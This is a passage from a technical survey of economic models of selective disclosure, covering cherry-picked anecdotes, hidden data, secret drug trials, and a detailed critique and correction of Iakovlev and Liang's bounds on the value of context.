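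Selection can even help a regulator who doesn't know about it. Suppose the noise is normal and she approves only drugs with a result above 3, which is the right cutoff for someone who gives wrong approvals about 12 times the weight of wrong rejections. If the company secretly shows the best of ten results, she approves 1.3% of useless drugs instead of 0.13%, but rejects 79% of effective ones instead of 98%. With that weighting, she is better off. A regulator with a cutoff near 0.84, as in the table, would approve 89% of useless drugs instead of 20%.

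### Why people choose extreme anecdotes

So far the agent has wanted the highest evaluation he can get. A newspaper might instead want its readers to think the economy is slightly better than it is. Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating with Anecdotes*, show that even an agent with such a moderate aim can end up choosing extreme evidence.

Let y be the true state of the economy. The newspaper has n anecdotes, each equal to y plus noise, and prints one. The reader wants her estimate to equal y, while the newspaper wants it to equal y + Δ, and each one's loss is the squared distance between the estimate and its target. The reader knows Δ but has no prior information about y.

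If she took the anecdote at face value, the newspaper would print one close to y + Δ. Knowing this, she would subtract Δ. The newspaper would then look for an anecdote near y + 2Δ, she would subtract more, and so on. The process stops only because anecdotes become scarce far from the truth. If the newspaper aims at y + r, the nearest anecdote is on average only y + δ, with δ smaller than r. The reader subtracts δ, and neither side wants to change when

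r − δ = Δ.

When the newspaper has many anecdotes, one is nearly always close to its target, so r and δ are almost equal. They differ by as much as Δ only if the target is far out in the tail, where anecdotes are sparse. Even a small difference in preferences therefore leads a well-informed newspaper to print something close to its most extreme anecdote.

The newspaper gains nothing from this. The reader's estimate is still right on average, but it is less precise. Her expected loss is the variance of the printed anecdote, and the newspaper's is that variance plus Δ². Suppose the newspaper knows y exactly and has 100 anecdotes with standard normal noise. The anecdote closest to the truth has a variance of about 0.0003, and the highest about 0.18. Both sides would be better off if the newspaper could commit to printing the closest one. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, for common noise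 distributions and enough anecdotes, a newspaper that could commit would choose this kind of unbiased reporting.

They also ask whether a reader should listen to an expert with many anecdotes and different preferences or a friend with few anecdotes who shares her preferences. If the noise is normally distributed, an expert with enough anecdotes is always the better choice, because even his most extreme anecdote becomes precise once she corrects for the bias. With Laplace noise, which has thicker tails, the variance of the most extreme anecdote instead approaches π²/6, or about 1.64, as the number of anecdotes grows. A friend who knows the truth and picks the closer of two anecdotes gives her a variance of only 0.5, so she learns more from the friend if the expert's preferences are different enough from hers.

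### Making bad data look like good data

An agent with a large dataset may be able to show as much of it as he likes. In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023), the evaluator doesn't know how much data the agent has. If she did, she would notice any missing observations, and the classic unravelling argument would apply.

In Gao's example, a company wants to prove that a prediction algorithm is good. Each test has one of four outcomes, and their frequencies depend on whether the algorithm is good or bad.

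| Outcome | Good algorithm | Bad algorithm | 300 tests of a bad algorithm | Tests the company shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 10% | 30% | 90 | 20 |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 30 | 20 |

The company drops 100 tests, and the remaining 200 look exactly like the full results of a good algorithm. It can't imitate more than 200 tests because it would run out of tests with outcome 1. Imitating any number of tests of a good algorithm takes 3/2 times as many tests of a bad one, where 3/2 is the largest ratio, over all outcomes, of the good algorithm's frequency to the bad algorithm's. Gao proves that in large datasets, however many outcomes there are, these maximum ratios are the only features of the data's distribution that matter.

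The evaluator can't detect the deletion from the pattern of results, because an honest company with a good algorithm would show the same pattern. Her only clue is the size of the dataset. Suppose good and bad algorithms are equally common, no company has more than 1,000 tests, and the number of tests follows a triangular distribution with its peak at 500. Under Gao's formulas, she believes that a company showing fewer than 333 tests in the good pattern has a 31% chance of having a good algorithm. The chance rises to 57% at 500 tests and to 100% above 667, because no company with a bad algorithm could show that many tests in the good pattern.

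The deception therefore hurts honest companies that have good algorithms but little data. A good algorithm with 300 tests gets 0.31, though full information would give it 1. A bad algorithm with 750 tests can show 500 of them and get 0.57 instead of 0. As in the Dye model, bad agents gain because the evaluator can't distinguish them from good agents who can't prove that they have nothing more to show.

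With three levels of quality, an agent with a worse algorithm can get a higher evaluation than one with a better algorithm. Gao adds a medium algorithm that produces outcome 4 only 5% of the time. Because outcome 4 is so rare, an agent with this algorithm must run twice as many tests as it reports to match a good algorithm's results. With 1,000 tests, it can report only 500 that look like a good algorithm's results, while an agent with the bad algorithm can report 667 and so gets the higher evaluation.

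### Suspicion about further experiments

An agent may also be able to produce new evidence in private. In the United States, drug companies have to register some trials in advance and report the results, but they can run others after approval and hide what they find. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), who examined 4,209 trials whose results had to be reported by law and found that only 40.9% were reported within the one-year deadline.

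In this model, the agent commits to one public experiment and to publishing its result, as in Bayesian persuasion. But he may then run more experiments in private and publish only the results he likes. Only the agent knows how many more he can run.

One of their examples has three possible actions. Suppose the actions are how many patients a doctor treats with a drug. She treats none if the chance that the drug works is below 1/3, two if it is from 1/3 to 2/3, and three if it is higher. The drug company wants her to treat as many as possible. If the initial chance is 1/4, the company's best public trial is one that every working drug passes and two thirds of useless drugs also pass. A pass raises the chance to exactly 1/3, so she treats two patients. Three quarters of drugs pass, so she treats 1.5 patients on average, compared with 0.75 if the trial revealed whether the drug works.

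But once the drug has passed, the company has a reason to run a second, fully revealing trial in secret. If the drug works, the company publishes the result and the doctor treats three patients. If not, it says nothing and hopes that she still treats two. A doctor who suspects this will see the lack of a second result as bad news. She then puts the chance that the drug works slightly below 1/3 and treats nobody. The company would do better if it could promise not to investigate further.

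Dai and colleagues show that, in examples like this one, the agent can always get the payoff he would get with full commitment if the best public experiment never leaves the evaluator with a belief that the agent would want to improve by revealing more. For instance, if the initial chance were 3/4, the doctor would treat three patients without any trial, and the company would gain nothing from a secret one. If the best public experiment can leave the evaluator with such a belief, then for some kinds of uncertainty about the number of private experiments, no equilibrium gives the agent as much as full commitment would.

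Being able to run more trials does not hurt the company if the doctor knows how many it can run. If she knows that it can run exactly five more, for example, it can run five uninformative trials and publish them all, which proves that it has hidden no results. If she is almost certain of the number, there is still an equilibrium in which the company gets nearly its full commitment payoff.

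## How much the best-chosen facts can move a trusting evaluator

An agent who knows which facts are favourable can easily mislead an evaluator who takes selected evidence at face value. Suppose again that each signal is favourable with probability 0.8 for a good agent and 0.4 for a bad one. A bad agent with 100 signals has about 40 favourable ones. If he shows ten of them and the evaluator ignores how he chose them, her estimate of the chance that he is good rises from 0.5 to 0.999.

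Iakovlev and Liang study an agent who knows his covariates but not what the nonstandard ones mean. They prove that when there are many covariates, he should expect almost no gain from disclosure. This holds even if someone who understands every covariate picks the ones that help him most, and the evaluator takes them at face value.

### From disclosed facts to a gain

Suppose that an agent with covariate list x shows the nonstandard covariates in a set H. Let C(H) be the set of lists that agree with his on H and on the standard covariates. A trusting evaluator who knows the type function f reports the average type over these lists:

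ŷ(H) = (1 / |C(H)|) · Σ f(x′), summed over the lists x′ in C(H).

Each fact he shows halves the number of types she averages over. If s of the n covariates are standard, she averages over 2^(n−s) types when he shows nothing and 2^(n−s−|H|) when he shows H.

If u(ŷ, y) is the agent's payoff, his value of context is

v(f, x) = max u(ŷ(H), y) − u(ŷ(∅), y),

where the maximum runs over all sets H of at most h nonstandard covariates. It is never negative, because he can always show nothing.

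The best-chosen facts can move a trusting evaluator a lot for some type functions f, as in the earlier example where an agent gains c by showing that x₂ matches x₁, and not at all for others. An agent who doesn't know f has to average the effect over the possible functions, weighting each by how likely he thinks it is.

In the smallest interesting case, there are two covariates, both nonstandard, and the agent can show at most one. Suppose a separate fair coin flip sets the type of each of the four lists to 0 or 1. An agent with the list (1, 1) who shows x₁ gets the average of the types for (1, 1) and (1, 0). If he shows x₂, he gets the average for (1, 1) and (0, 1). If he shows nothing, he gets the average of all four. Over the 16 possible functions, the best of these three evaluations averages 21/32, or about 0.656. Showing nothing averages 0.5, so his expected value of context is about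 0.156.

Adding covariates has two opposite effects on how far the agent can move the evaluation. He has more sets to choose from, which raises the best evaluation he can get. But if he must still hide a fixed share of his covariates, each evaluation also averages over more types, so it tends to fall closer to the overall mean.

### What the agent believes about the type function

Iakovlev and Liang's result rests on two assumptions about the agent's prior, meaning his beliefs about f before he learns anything about it.

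The first is exchangeability. Once the standard covariates are fixed, there are 2^(n−s) ways to fill in the others, and f gives each resulting list a type. The prior is exchangeable if any reshuffling of the types among these lists is as likely as the original arrangement. This holds if a separate coin toss determines each list's type. It fails if the type always lies between 1 and 2 when a particular nonstandard covariate is 1, and between 0 and 1 when it is 0, because the agent then knows that some lists are better than others.

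Iakovlev and Liang describe such an agent as agnostic about how the labels and values of the nonstandard covariates affect the type. Their formal condition, exchangeability, is much stronger than this suggests. In a variant of one of their examples, suppose a single covariate decides the type, but the agent knows neither which covariate it is nor whether 1 or 0 is the good value. Renaming the covariates or swapping their zeros and ones would not change his beliefs. Yet with two covariates, the lists (0, 0) and (1, 1) always have different types, while (0, 0) and (0, 1) have the same type half the time. The prior is therefore not exchangeable, and the expected gain stays at 1/4 however many covariates there are.

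Three binary covariates can be renamed and recoded in 48 ways, but the eight possible lists of their values can be reshuffled in 40,320 ways. Exchangeability requires the agent's beliefs to stay the same under all 40,320. In effect, he must think that two people who differ in one covariate are no more alike than two people who differ in all three.

The second assumption, constant unpredictability, is that the spread of types and the agent's uncertainty about them do not depend on n. Formally, the types for every n must have the same joint distribution as the first 2^(n−s) members of one infinite exchangeable sequence. Extra covariates then describe people in finer detail without making the population more or less varied. Separate tosses of the same coin satisfy this assumption too. It fails if a coin toss gives each list a type of either 1/n or 1 − 1/n. With two covariates everyone has type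 1/2 and there is nothing to predict, but with 100 the types are 0.01 and 0.99.

The signals in the opening example don't fit these assumptions either. Each extra signal adds information about the agent's type, and everybody knows which signals are favourable. Iakovlev and Liang note that the expected value of context would not vanish if covariates were independent signals of this kind.

### Why the expected gain vanishes

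Under these two assumptions, Iakovlev and Liang prove that every agent's expected value of context goes to zero as n grows if he can show at most a fixed share α_h < 1 of the covariates. Their proof replaces the evaluations with independent ones, approximates those by normal distributions and then bounds the largest. A shorter proof for independent 0/1 types also gives a bound for every n.

Let all the covariates be nonstandard, let each list's type be an independent draw with mean μ, and suppose the agent wants a high evaluation. The proof uses the idea of a sub-Gaussian variable. A variable X with mean m is σ-sub-Gaussian if

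E[exp(λ(X − m))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ.

Roughly, large deviations are no more likely than for a normal variable with standard deviation σ.

**One evaluation.** By Hoeffding's lemma, which appears in *Lecture Notes* (2019), any variable confined to an interval is sub-Gaussian with σ equal to half the interval's length. For a 0/1 type, σ is therefore 0.5. Averaging N independent types divides this by √N. An agent who shows at most h facts leaves the evaluator with at least 2^(n−h) types to average, so every evaluation he can obtain is sub-Gaussian with

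σ = 0.5 · 2^(−(n−h)/2).

**The best evaluation.** Let K be the number of sets he could show, including the empty one. Call the resulting evaluations Z₁ to Z_K, and let M be the largest of the differences Z_k − μ. For any λ > 0,

exp(λE[M]) ≤ E[exp(λM)] ≤ Σ E[exp(λ(Z_k − μ))] ≤ K · exp(λ²σ²/2).

The first inequality holds because the exponential function is convex. The second holds because the largest of K positive numbers is no larger than their sum, and the third applies the bound for one evaluation to each term. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

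E[M] ≤ (ln K)/λ + λσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln K). Silence earns μ on average, so E[M] is the expected value of context, and

expected value of context ≤ 0.5 · 2^(−(n−h)/2) · √(2 ln K).

The evaluations overlap heavily because the agent's own type enters all of them, but the argument does not require independence. *Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) contains a similar inequality for dependent variables, with the constant 2 instead of √2.

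The number of sets, K, is at most 2^n, so √(2 ln K) is at most about 1.18√n. The other factor halves each time the number of hidden covariates rises by two. The table gives results for an agent who can show half of his covariates.

| Covariates (n) | Sets he could show (K) | √(2 ln K) | Fewest types averaged | σ | Bound on expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 638 | 3.6 | 32 | 0.088 | 0.32 |
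| 20 | 616,666 | 5.2 | 1,024 | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| 40 | about 620 billion | 7.4 | 1,048,576 | 0.00049 | 0.0036 |

From the first row to the last, the number of sets grows about a billionfold, but this only doubles the factor by which choice can raise the gain, while σ falls by a factor of 181. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) describes normal variables as almost bounded, since they fall within three standard deviations of their mean about 99.7% of the time. With 20 covariates and a fair coin, the evaluation from any particular ten facts therefore nearly always lies within 0.047 of 0.5. Choosing among 616,666 sets lets the agent find a more extreme evaluation, but evaluations quickly become rarer the further they are from 0.5.

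The bound is loose when n is small. For two covariates and one disclosure it gives 0.52, although the true value is 0.156 and the average gain cannot exceed 0.5 when the coin is fair.

The agent must also be required to hide a fixed share of his covariates, however many he has. Suppose he has 20 and can show up to 19. Even if his type is 0, he can usually get an evaluation of at least 0.875. He shows 17 covariates and hides three, so the evaluator averages his type with seven others. He can choose the three in 1,140 ways, and each choice has a 1 in 128 chance that all seven other types are 1. On average, about nine of the choices therefore give him an evaluation of 0.875.

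### Other priors and other payoffs

The bound does not require independent types. Suppose the coin has an unknown bias p, drawn at random before the tosses. A high type for one list then makes high types for the others more likely. But the tosses are independent once p is fixed, so the bound holds for every p and therefore on average. De Finetti's theorem extends this to every prior that satisfies the two assumptions, because any infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent ones. If types lie between −ȳ and ȳ instead of 0 and 1, the factor 0.5 becomes ȳ. If s covariates are standard, n − s replaces n.

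The bound depends almost entirely on exchangeability. Under exchangeability, showing a set of facts is equivalent to drawing a random sample without replacement from the types assigned by f, and disclosing nothing yields the average of the whole population. Hoeffding also proved that his bound holds for such draws from a finite population. The bound therefore holds separately for each n, even if the spread of types changes with n, as long as the types stay within the same limits. Constant unpredictability matters more for the comparison with an algorithm, whose advantage would shrink if types became less varied.

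The result also doesn't require the agent to want a high evaluation. Iakovlev and Liang allow any payoff that changes by at most a constant B per unit of change in the evaluation. The evaluator might now err in either direction, so K becomes 2K in the formula, and the whole bound is multiplied by B. For an agent who wants an accurate evaluation, with payoff −(ŷ − y)² and types of 0 or 1, B is 2. If he can show half of his covariates, his expected gain is at most 0.17 with 20 covariates and 0.0073 with 40.

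### How rare the exceptions are

The average can vanish even though one fact is worth c in the example, because the prior gives functions like that one almost no weight. With 20 covariates, there are 2^1,048,576 ways to assign a type of 0 or 1 to every list. Choosing each list's type by a fair coin flip makes all these assignments equally likely, and only 38 of them make the type depend solely on whether x₁ matches one other covariate.

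Most functions that would give a few facts a large effect are less tidy than these 38, but even together they are extremely rare. The exponential inequality in the proof implies that, with 20 covariates and at most ten disclosed, the probability that some choice of facts raises the evaluation by 0.2 or more is below 10^(−29).

This makes the theorem harder to apply to a real applicant or patient. Iakovlev and Liang motivate the prior as a lack of knowledge about the nonstandard covariates, and point out that evaluators would already ask for any covariate known to be highly predictive. That is a good reason to doubt that the agent knows which fact matters, but a weaker reason to think that no small group of facts does. An agent with the coin-toss prior is practically certain that ten of his 20 covariates, whichever ten they are, reveal almost nothing about his type. An agent who merely did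 not know which facts mattered could give much more weight to simple functions, and the expected gain might then persist.

### The best-placed agent

Even if each agent's expected gain is small, someone may still gain a lot. With 20 covariates there are about a million lists, and for any f, some of the people they describe will gain more than others. Iakovlev and Liang therefore also bound the expected value of the largest gain in the population.

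It might seem that every one of the 2^n agents brings K new evaluations to the comparison. But agents who show the same values of the same covariates get the same evaluation. Each covariate is either hidden, shown as 0 or shown as 1, so there are at most 3^n different disclosures. Putting 3^n in place of K gives, for agents who want high evaluations,

expected largest gain ≤ 0.5 · 2^(−(n−h)/2) · √(2n ln 3).

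If agents can show half of their covariates, the bound on the largest gain in the population is 0.10 for n = 20 and 0.0046 for n = 40, only slightly more than the bounds for a single agent. The population doubles with each new covariate, but the bound depends on the number of agents only through the square root of a logarithm. Iakovlev and Liang later use this largest gain to bound what agents can achieve in their disclosure game.

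With s standard covariates, the evaluator sees 2^s separate groups, one for each combination of their values. The number of different disclosures is then at most 2^s · 3^(n−s), and the largest gain still goes to zero if s stays fixed as n grows.

### A variance in place of a standard deviation

*The Value of Context* gives a faster rate of decline than this. Iakovlev and Liang approximate the evaluations by normal variables, and the expected maximum of K such variables is at most their standard deviation times √(2 ln K). They scale the types to have variance 1, so each evaluation has variance 2^(−(n−s−h)). The paper multiplies √(2 ln K) by this variance instead of its square root. It therefore has the expected gain shrinking like √n · 2^(−(1−α_h)n), when the argument only supports √n · 2^(−(1−α_h)n/2).

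A simple strategy confirms that the faster rate is wrong. Suppose there are 40 covariates, the types are fair coin tosses, and the agent can show 20 facts. He considers only one fixed set of 20 and shows it if it helps him. The difference between his evaluation with the set shown and without it is nearly normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 0.00049. Since he shows the set only when the difference is positive, he gains about 0.4 standard deviations on average, or 0.00019. The paper's expression would limit his gain to 0.000006 even if he searched through all 620 billion sets.

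The difference between the two expressions widens as n grows, so a larger constant can't correct the faster rate. The limit is still right, because the corrected expression also goes to zero, but it takes about twice as many covariates to make the gain equally small. The rate for the best-placed agent has the same error, and its limit is also still right.

### A conversation or an algorithm

The slower rate matters more when Iakovlev and Liang compare human evaluators with algorithms. Their algorithm sees the same share α_b of the nonstandard covariates for everyone. The human sees a smaller share, α_h, but sees the facts that help this particular agent most. Iakovlev and Liang conclude that, for large enough n, an agent whose payoff is a strictly convex function of his evaluation, so that he benefits from a better-informed evaluator, should prefer the algorithm. An agent with a strictly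 concave payoff should prefer the human, even if she sees the facts that help him least. The algorithm's information changes the agent's expected payoff in proportion to the variance of its evaluations, which shrinks like 2^(−(1−α_b)n), while the effect of choosing the facts is proportional to a standard deviation. With the corrected rate, the argument requires α_b > (1 + α_h)/2, and not just α_b > α_h. If the human can take in 10% of the covariates, the algorithm needs more than 55%. Their proof's condition for how many covariates are enough also relies on the faster rate and no longer follows. Below the new threshold, the conclusion can be false. Suppose the payoff is ŷ², types are fair coin tosses, and the algorithm sees 20 of 40 covariates while the human sees four. The algorithm's information adds 0.00000024 to the agent's expected payoff, but the choice between silence and one fixed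 set of four facts already adds about 0.0000007.

Iakovlev and Liang note that large language models blur the distinction, because people can converse with them as they would with a doctor. They suggest that an agent who cares about accuracy should still prefer an algorithm trained on many covariates to a conversation with ChatGPT that reveals fewer. Under the corrected argument, "many" must mean more than half of all the covariates that could describe a person, which is hard to meet when the list has no natural end. The last example also shows that both evaluators learn very little under this prior. An algorithm that sees 20 of 40 covariates typically moves its estimate by about 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Iakovlev and Liang cite studies in which algorithms outperformed experts at medical diagnosis and at predicting pretrial misconduct. Such accuracy must come from the standard covariates,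 or from patterns in the others that are almost impossible under the coin-toss prior.

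## What survives when the evaluator reads the choice of covariates

A strategic evaluator also learns from which facts the agent chooses to show, so she might be easier to move than a trusting one. Iakovlev and Liang analyse this possibility in a disclosure game and give a short proof that no agent can gain more there than the best-placed agent gains from a trusting evaluator. The proof works if agents don't randomise and no two disclosures tie for the highest evaluation. Otherwise agents can gain more, and if they can show more than half of their covariates, some can gain a lot however many covariates there are.

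### The disclosure game

In the game, the agent and the evaluator both know the type function f, but only the agent knows his covariate list. He shows her the true values of some nonstandard covariates, and she then reports an evaluation ŷ. His payoff u(ŷ) depends only on the evaluation, and here he always wants it to be higher. Uncertainty about f matters only outside the game, where the theorem averages the highest payoff in each game over the functions that the prior allows. It is simplest to assume that there are no standard covariates, because they would divide the agents into groups that the evaluator can tell apart, each playing its own game.

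The paper's definition of the game lets an agent show a set of nonstandard covariates of any size. Taken literally, this would bring back unravelling. Suppose there are 40 covariates and each list's type is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of the roughly one trillion possible agents could then show his whole list and prove that his type is almost exactly 1. The comparison with a trusting evaluator makes sense only if the capacity limit h also applies in the game. If agents can show at most 20 of the 40 covariates, every disclosure has at least 2²⁰ possible senders, or about a million.

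Universal silence was not an equilibrium in the interview, because the evaluator can attribute a disclosure only to senders who could have made it. Ali and colleagues impose the same restriction. In general, universal silence is an equilibrium exactly when every disclosure within capacity could have come from at least one type at or below the mean, so that the evaluator can value the disclosure no more highly than silence. This condition always holds in Jiang's hedge fund example, because investors can suspect that a fund has left a long run of earlier losses out of any record it publishes.

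The condition almost always holds when there are many covariates and a fair coin toss sets each list's type. A disclosure breaks it only if every list consistent with that disclosure has type 1. Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, note that in a random function such a disclosure hides at most log₂(3n) of the n covariates. With 20 covariates, the limit is five, so an agent who must hide ten can't rule out type 0. Universal silence is therefore nearly always an equilibrium under a prior that Iakovlev and Liang use.

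### Why the best-paid disclosure earns only its face value

In any equilibrium in which no agent randomises, let d be the disclosure with the highest evaluation among those that agents actually make. Suppose for now that no other disclosure is evaluated as highly. Then every agent who can send d does, so the evaluator learns nothing from their choice to send it. She averages the types of all the lists that match the disclosed facts, just as a trusting evaluator would.

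The highest evaluation in the equilibrium is therefore the face-value evaluation of some disclosure, so it can't be higher than the best face-value evaluation available to any agent. This is the argument behind Iakovlev and Liang's Proposition 1. As n grows, the best-placed agent's expected gain from a trusting evaluator goes to zero, so the largest expected gain in these equilibria does too.

Both equilibria of the interview fit this pattern because the top evaluation in each, 8 for reading in one and 7 for climbing in the other, equals face value. Lower evaluations can differ from face value, as when the applicant who only climbs gets 4 instead of 7.

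This resembles unravelling, in that the agents with the best option separate first and leave a worse pool behind. But in the classic argument the best type has proof that nobody else can produce, so he is evaluated at his true type. Here, everyone with the same 10 or 20 facts can produce the same proof, so the best type gets the same evaluation as all of them. With 40 covariates, 20 disclosures and types spread evenly between 0 and 1, full unravelling would give the best agent almost 1. By the earlier bound for the best-placed agent, the expected top evaluation in the limited game is at most 0.505.

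An individual agent can still do better with a strategic evaluator than with a trusting one. Change the interview so that an applicant who only reads is worth 10, one who only climbs is worth 6, one who does both is worth 4 and one who does neither is worth 0. The mean is still 5. At face value, mentioning climbing earns 5, the average of 6 and 4, so the applicant who only climbs gains nothing by mentioning it. Mentioning reading earns 7, and in one equilibrium both types of applicant who read do so. The employer then infers that anyone who mentions climbing doesn't read, so the applicant who only climbs gets 6 by mentioning it. Iakovlev and Liang describe such an agent as able to "sneak in" information about facts he doesn't show. This is consistent with Proposition 1, because 6 is less than the 7 that the best-placed applicants get at face value.

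The formal statement of the proposition needs one correction, because it compares the highest payoff in the disclosure game with the value of context, which is a difference between two payoffs. If every agent had type 1 and the payoff were the evaluation itself, the highest payoff would be 1 and the value of context would be 0, so the stated inequality would fail even though disclosure changes nothing. Subtracting u(ŷ(∅)), the payoff from the overall mean, from the game's highest payoff makes the two comparable. The argument then works for every f separately, and therefore also on average.

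### When two disclosures tie

The proof assumes that an agent who can send the disclosure with the highest payoff must send it. If another disclosure gives the same payoff, he can send that one instead, and low types can then spread across several disclosures.

Suppose there are two covariates, agents can show one of them, and the type is 1 when the two values differ and 0 when they match. An evaluator who takes disclosures at face value reports 1/2 whatever she sees, because each disclosure leaves one agent of each type.

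In the strategic game, let agent 10 show that x₁ is 1 and agent 01 show that x₂ is 1. Agent 11 shows one or the other with equal probability, and agent 00 stays silent. Each disclosure then comes from one agent of type 1, who always makes it, and from agent 11, who is of type 0 and makes it half the time. Its evaluation is therefore 1/(1 + ½) = 2/3. Agent 00 gets 0, and the evaluator assumes that anyone who shows a 0 is agent 00. No agent can do better by deviating, and three of the four get more than any agent could get from a trusting evaluator.

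The same outcome can arise without randomisation. Add a third covariate that has no effect on the type, and keep the capacity at one.

| Lists | Type | Shows | Face-value evaluation | Strategic evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 101 | 1 | x₁ = 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 110 | 0 | x₁ = 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 010, 011 | 1 | x₂ = 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 111 | 0 | x₂ = 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 000, 001 | 0 | nothing | 1/2 | 0 |

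The third covariate determines which disclosure agents 110 and 111 each use, so it replaces the coin. This is a pure-strategy equilibrium in which the highest evaluation is 2/3, although the value of context is zero for everyone. The argument for Proposition 1 therefore fails as stated, without a condition on ties.

More covariates don't necessarily remove the problem. Suppose there are n covariates, with n even, the type is 1 when an odd number of them are ones, and agents show half of them. A trusting evaluator still reports 1/2 after every disclosure, because a single hidden covariate is enough to make the two types equally likely. But suppose agents choose between two fixed halves of the covariates. An agent of type 1 always has an even number of ones in one half and an odd number in the other, and he shows the even half. Agents of type 0 have either two even halves or two odd halves,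 and only those with two even halves can imitate him. If these imitators split evenly between the halves, an evaluator who reads the selection again reports 2/3 after seeing an even half, and three quarters of all agents get this report. Blais and Tan use this division, and finer versions of it, to approximate the odd-or-even function by a list of simple tests.

Ties have no effect on Proposition 1 if the types are independent draws from a continuous distribution. If agents don't randomise, different disclosures come from separate groups of agents. The chance that two groups have the same average type is zero, so for almost every f, only one disclosure has the highest payoff in each equilibrium. If each type is instead 0 or 1, as in a coin toss, equal averages are common and the bound no longer follows.

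### How randomisation creates ties

When agents randomise, ties can arise even if no two groups have the same average, because the agents adjust their probabilities until two disclosures give them the same payoff. Suppose there are again two covariates and room for one disclosure. The type is 1 for agent 10, 0.95 for agent 01, 0.8 for agent 11 and 0 for agent 00.

Agent 10 can get at least 0.8 by showing that x₁ is 1, since only he and agent 11 can show it. Agent 01 can likewise get at least 0.8 by showing that x₂ is 1. Any other disclosure open to them is also open to agent 00, and a pool that includes him can't average more than 0.69. So agent 10 shows x₁ and agent 01 shows x₂. If agent 11 always shows x₁, he gets 0.9 but could get 0.95 by showing x₂. If he always shows x₂, he gets 0.875 but could get 1 by showing x₁. There is therefore no equilibrium in pure strategies.

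If agent 11 shows x₁ with probability 5/7 and x₂ with probability 2/7, either disclosure leads to an evaluation of about 0.917. That is higher than 0.9, the best evaluation any agent could get if the evaluator took disclosures at face value. Small changes to the four types would change the probabilities but not this conclusion.

Jiang finds a similar pattern in hedge funds. Managers sometimes publish early losses that they could have left out, and the investor rates the longer record as highly as the most flattering one. If every manager published the most flattering record, the investor would become so suspicious of it that some managers would prefer to publish the losses.

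### A law of large numbers for the wrong set

In their appendix, Iakovlev and Liang extend the result to mixed strategies. They claim only that the largest expected gain goes to zero as the number of covariates grows, not that Proposition 1's bound still holds for each f.

The proof starts correctly. Let X* be the set of agents who can send at least one disclosure that earns the highest evaluation. Every agent in X* will send such a disclosure, and no other agent can. The highest evaluation is therefore the average type in X*, even when its members split among many tied disclosures. X* must also be large, because every disclosure has at least 2^(n−h) possible senders.

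Iakovlev and Liang then apply the law of large numbers and conclude that the average type in X* approaches the prior mean. But the law covers sets fixed before the types are known, and X* depends on the types. For example, the set of all agents with type 1 also grows without limit under the coin-toss prior, but its average is always 1. X* can't usually be that set, since it has to contain every agent who could make the highest-payoff disclosures, but it can come close enough for the result to fail.

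A counterexample, which isn't in their paper, uses fair-coin types and agents who can show more than half of their covariates. Let r = n − h be the number that each agent must hide. Collect two kinds of list:

- every list with at most r ones, whatever its type;
- every list with exactly r + 1 ones and type 1.

Each agent in this collection has a disclosure that nobody outside it can send. An agent with at most r ones has at least h zeros, so he shows h zeros. Anyone else who can show those zeros also has at most r ones. An agent with r + 1 ones has only h − 1 zeros, so he shows all of them and a single 1, and hides the other r covariates, which are all 1s. Any other agent with the same h facts must have a 0 among those r covariates, so he has at most r ones.

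The collection therefore leaves out the type-0 agents with r + 1 ones without breaking the rule that every possible sender must belong. Those excluded agents are numerous. When n is large, there are about α_h/(1 − α_h) times as many lists with r + 1 ones as with r ones, and the number keeps falling by about the same factor with each step down. For every list with r + 1 ones, there are about

V = (1 − α_h)/(2α_h − 1)

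lists with fewer. Half of the lists with fewer ones have type 1, and half of those with r + 1 ones stay in the collection, all with type 1. The average type is therefore about

(V/2 + 1/2)/(V + 1/2) = α_h.

If agents can show three quarters of their covariates, V is 1/2 and the collection's average approaches 0.75 as the number of covariates grows. The average is about 0.743 with 40 covariates and about 0.747 with 80. The earlier upper bound on the expected best face-value evaluation is 0.647 with 40 covariates and falls to 0.506 with 80.

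### Turning the collection into an equilibrium

The collection isn't yet an equilibrium, because its members have to divide themselves among disclosures so that nobody wants to switch. If too many low types could use one disclosure, it would earn less than the others. The following construction avoids this for any type function and any capacity.

1. Consider every possible set of disclosures. For each, take all the agents who can send at least one of the disclosures in it, and find their average type. Choose the set with the highest average, A, and include any other disclosure that only these agents can send.
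2. Call these agents the top pool. A member with a type above A has a surplus, and a member with a type below A has a deficit. Across the pool, surpluses and deficits sum to zero.
3. Let the members randomise so that surpluses and deficits also cancel on each disclosure in use. Every such disclosure then earns A.
4. Set the top pool aside, and repeat these steps with the remaining agents until everyone has a pool.

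The third step requires proof that the members can always divide themselves in this way. If they couldn't, then by a version of Hall's marriage theorem for quantities, some group of low types would have a larger total deficit than the total surplus of all the high types who share a disclosure with them. Removing every disclosure this group can send would take the whole group out of the pool, and the only high types to drop out would be ones who share a disclosure with it. The pool would lose more deficit than surplus, so its average would rise above A. But A was already the highest possible average, so no such group exists.

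In the two-covariate tie example, the top pool is agents 10, 01 and 11, and A is 2/3. Agents 10 and 01 each have a surplus of 1/3. Agent 11 has a deficit of 2/3, and he cancels both surpluses by splitting equally between their disclosures.

Nobody wants to deviate from the finished arrangement. Agents outside the top pool can't send its disclosures, by construction. Members of the top pool could send some of the disclosures that later pools use, but they would get an evaluation no higher than A. If a later pool averaged more than A, adding it to the top pool would have raised the average in the first step. Nobody gains by sending an unused disclosure either, because the evaluator can believe it comes from a possible sender in the relevant pool whose type is no higher than that pool's evaluation. At least one such sender exists, since otherwise the disclosure would have produced a higher average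 on its own.

Every game of this kind therefore has an equilibrium, possibly a randomised one, in which beliefs are consistent with the evidence. Jiang's general method for solving disclosure games assumes that each agent can show all his evidence, which a capacity limit rules out.

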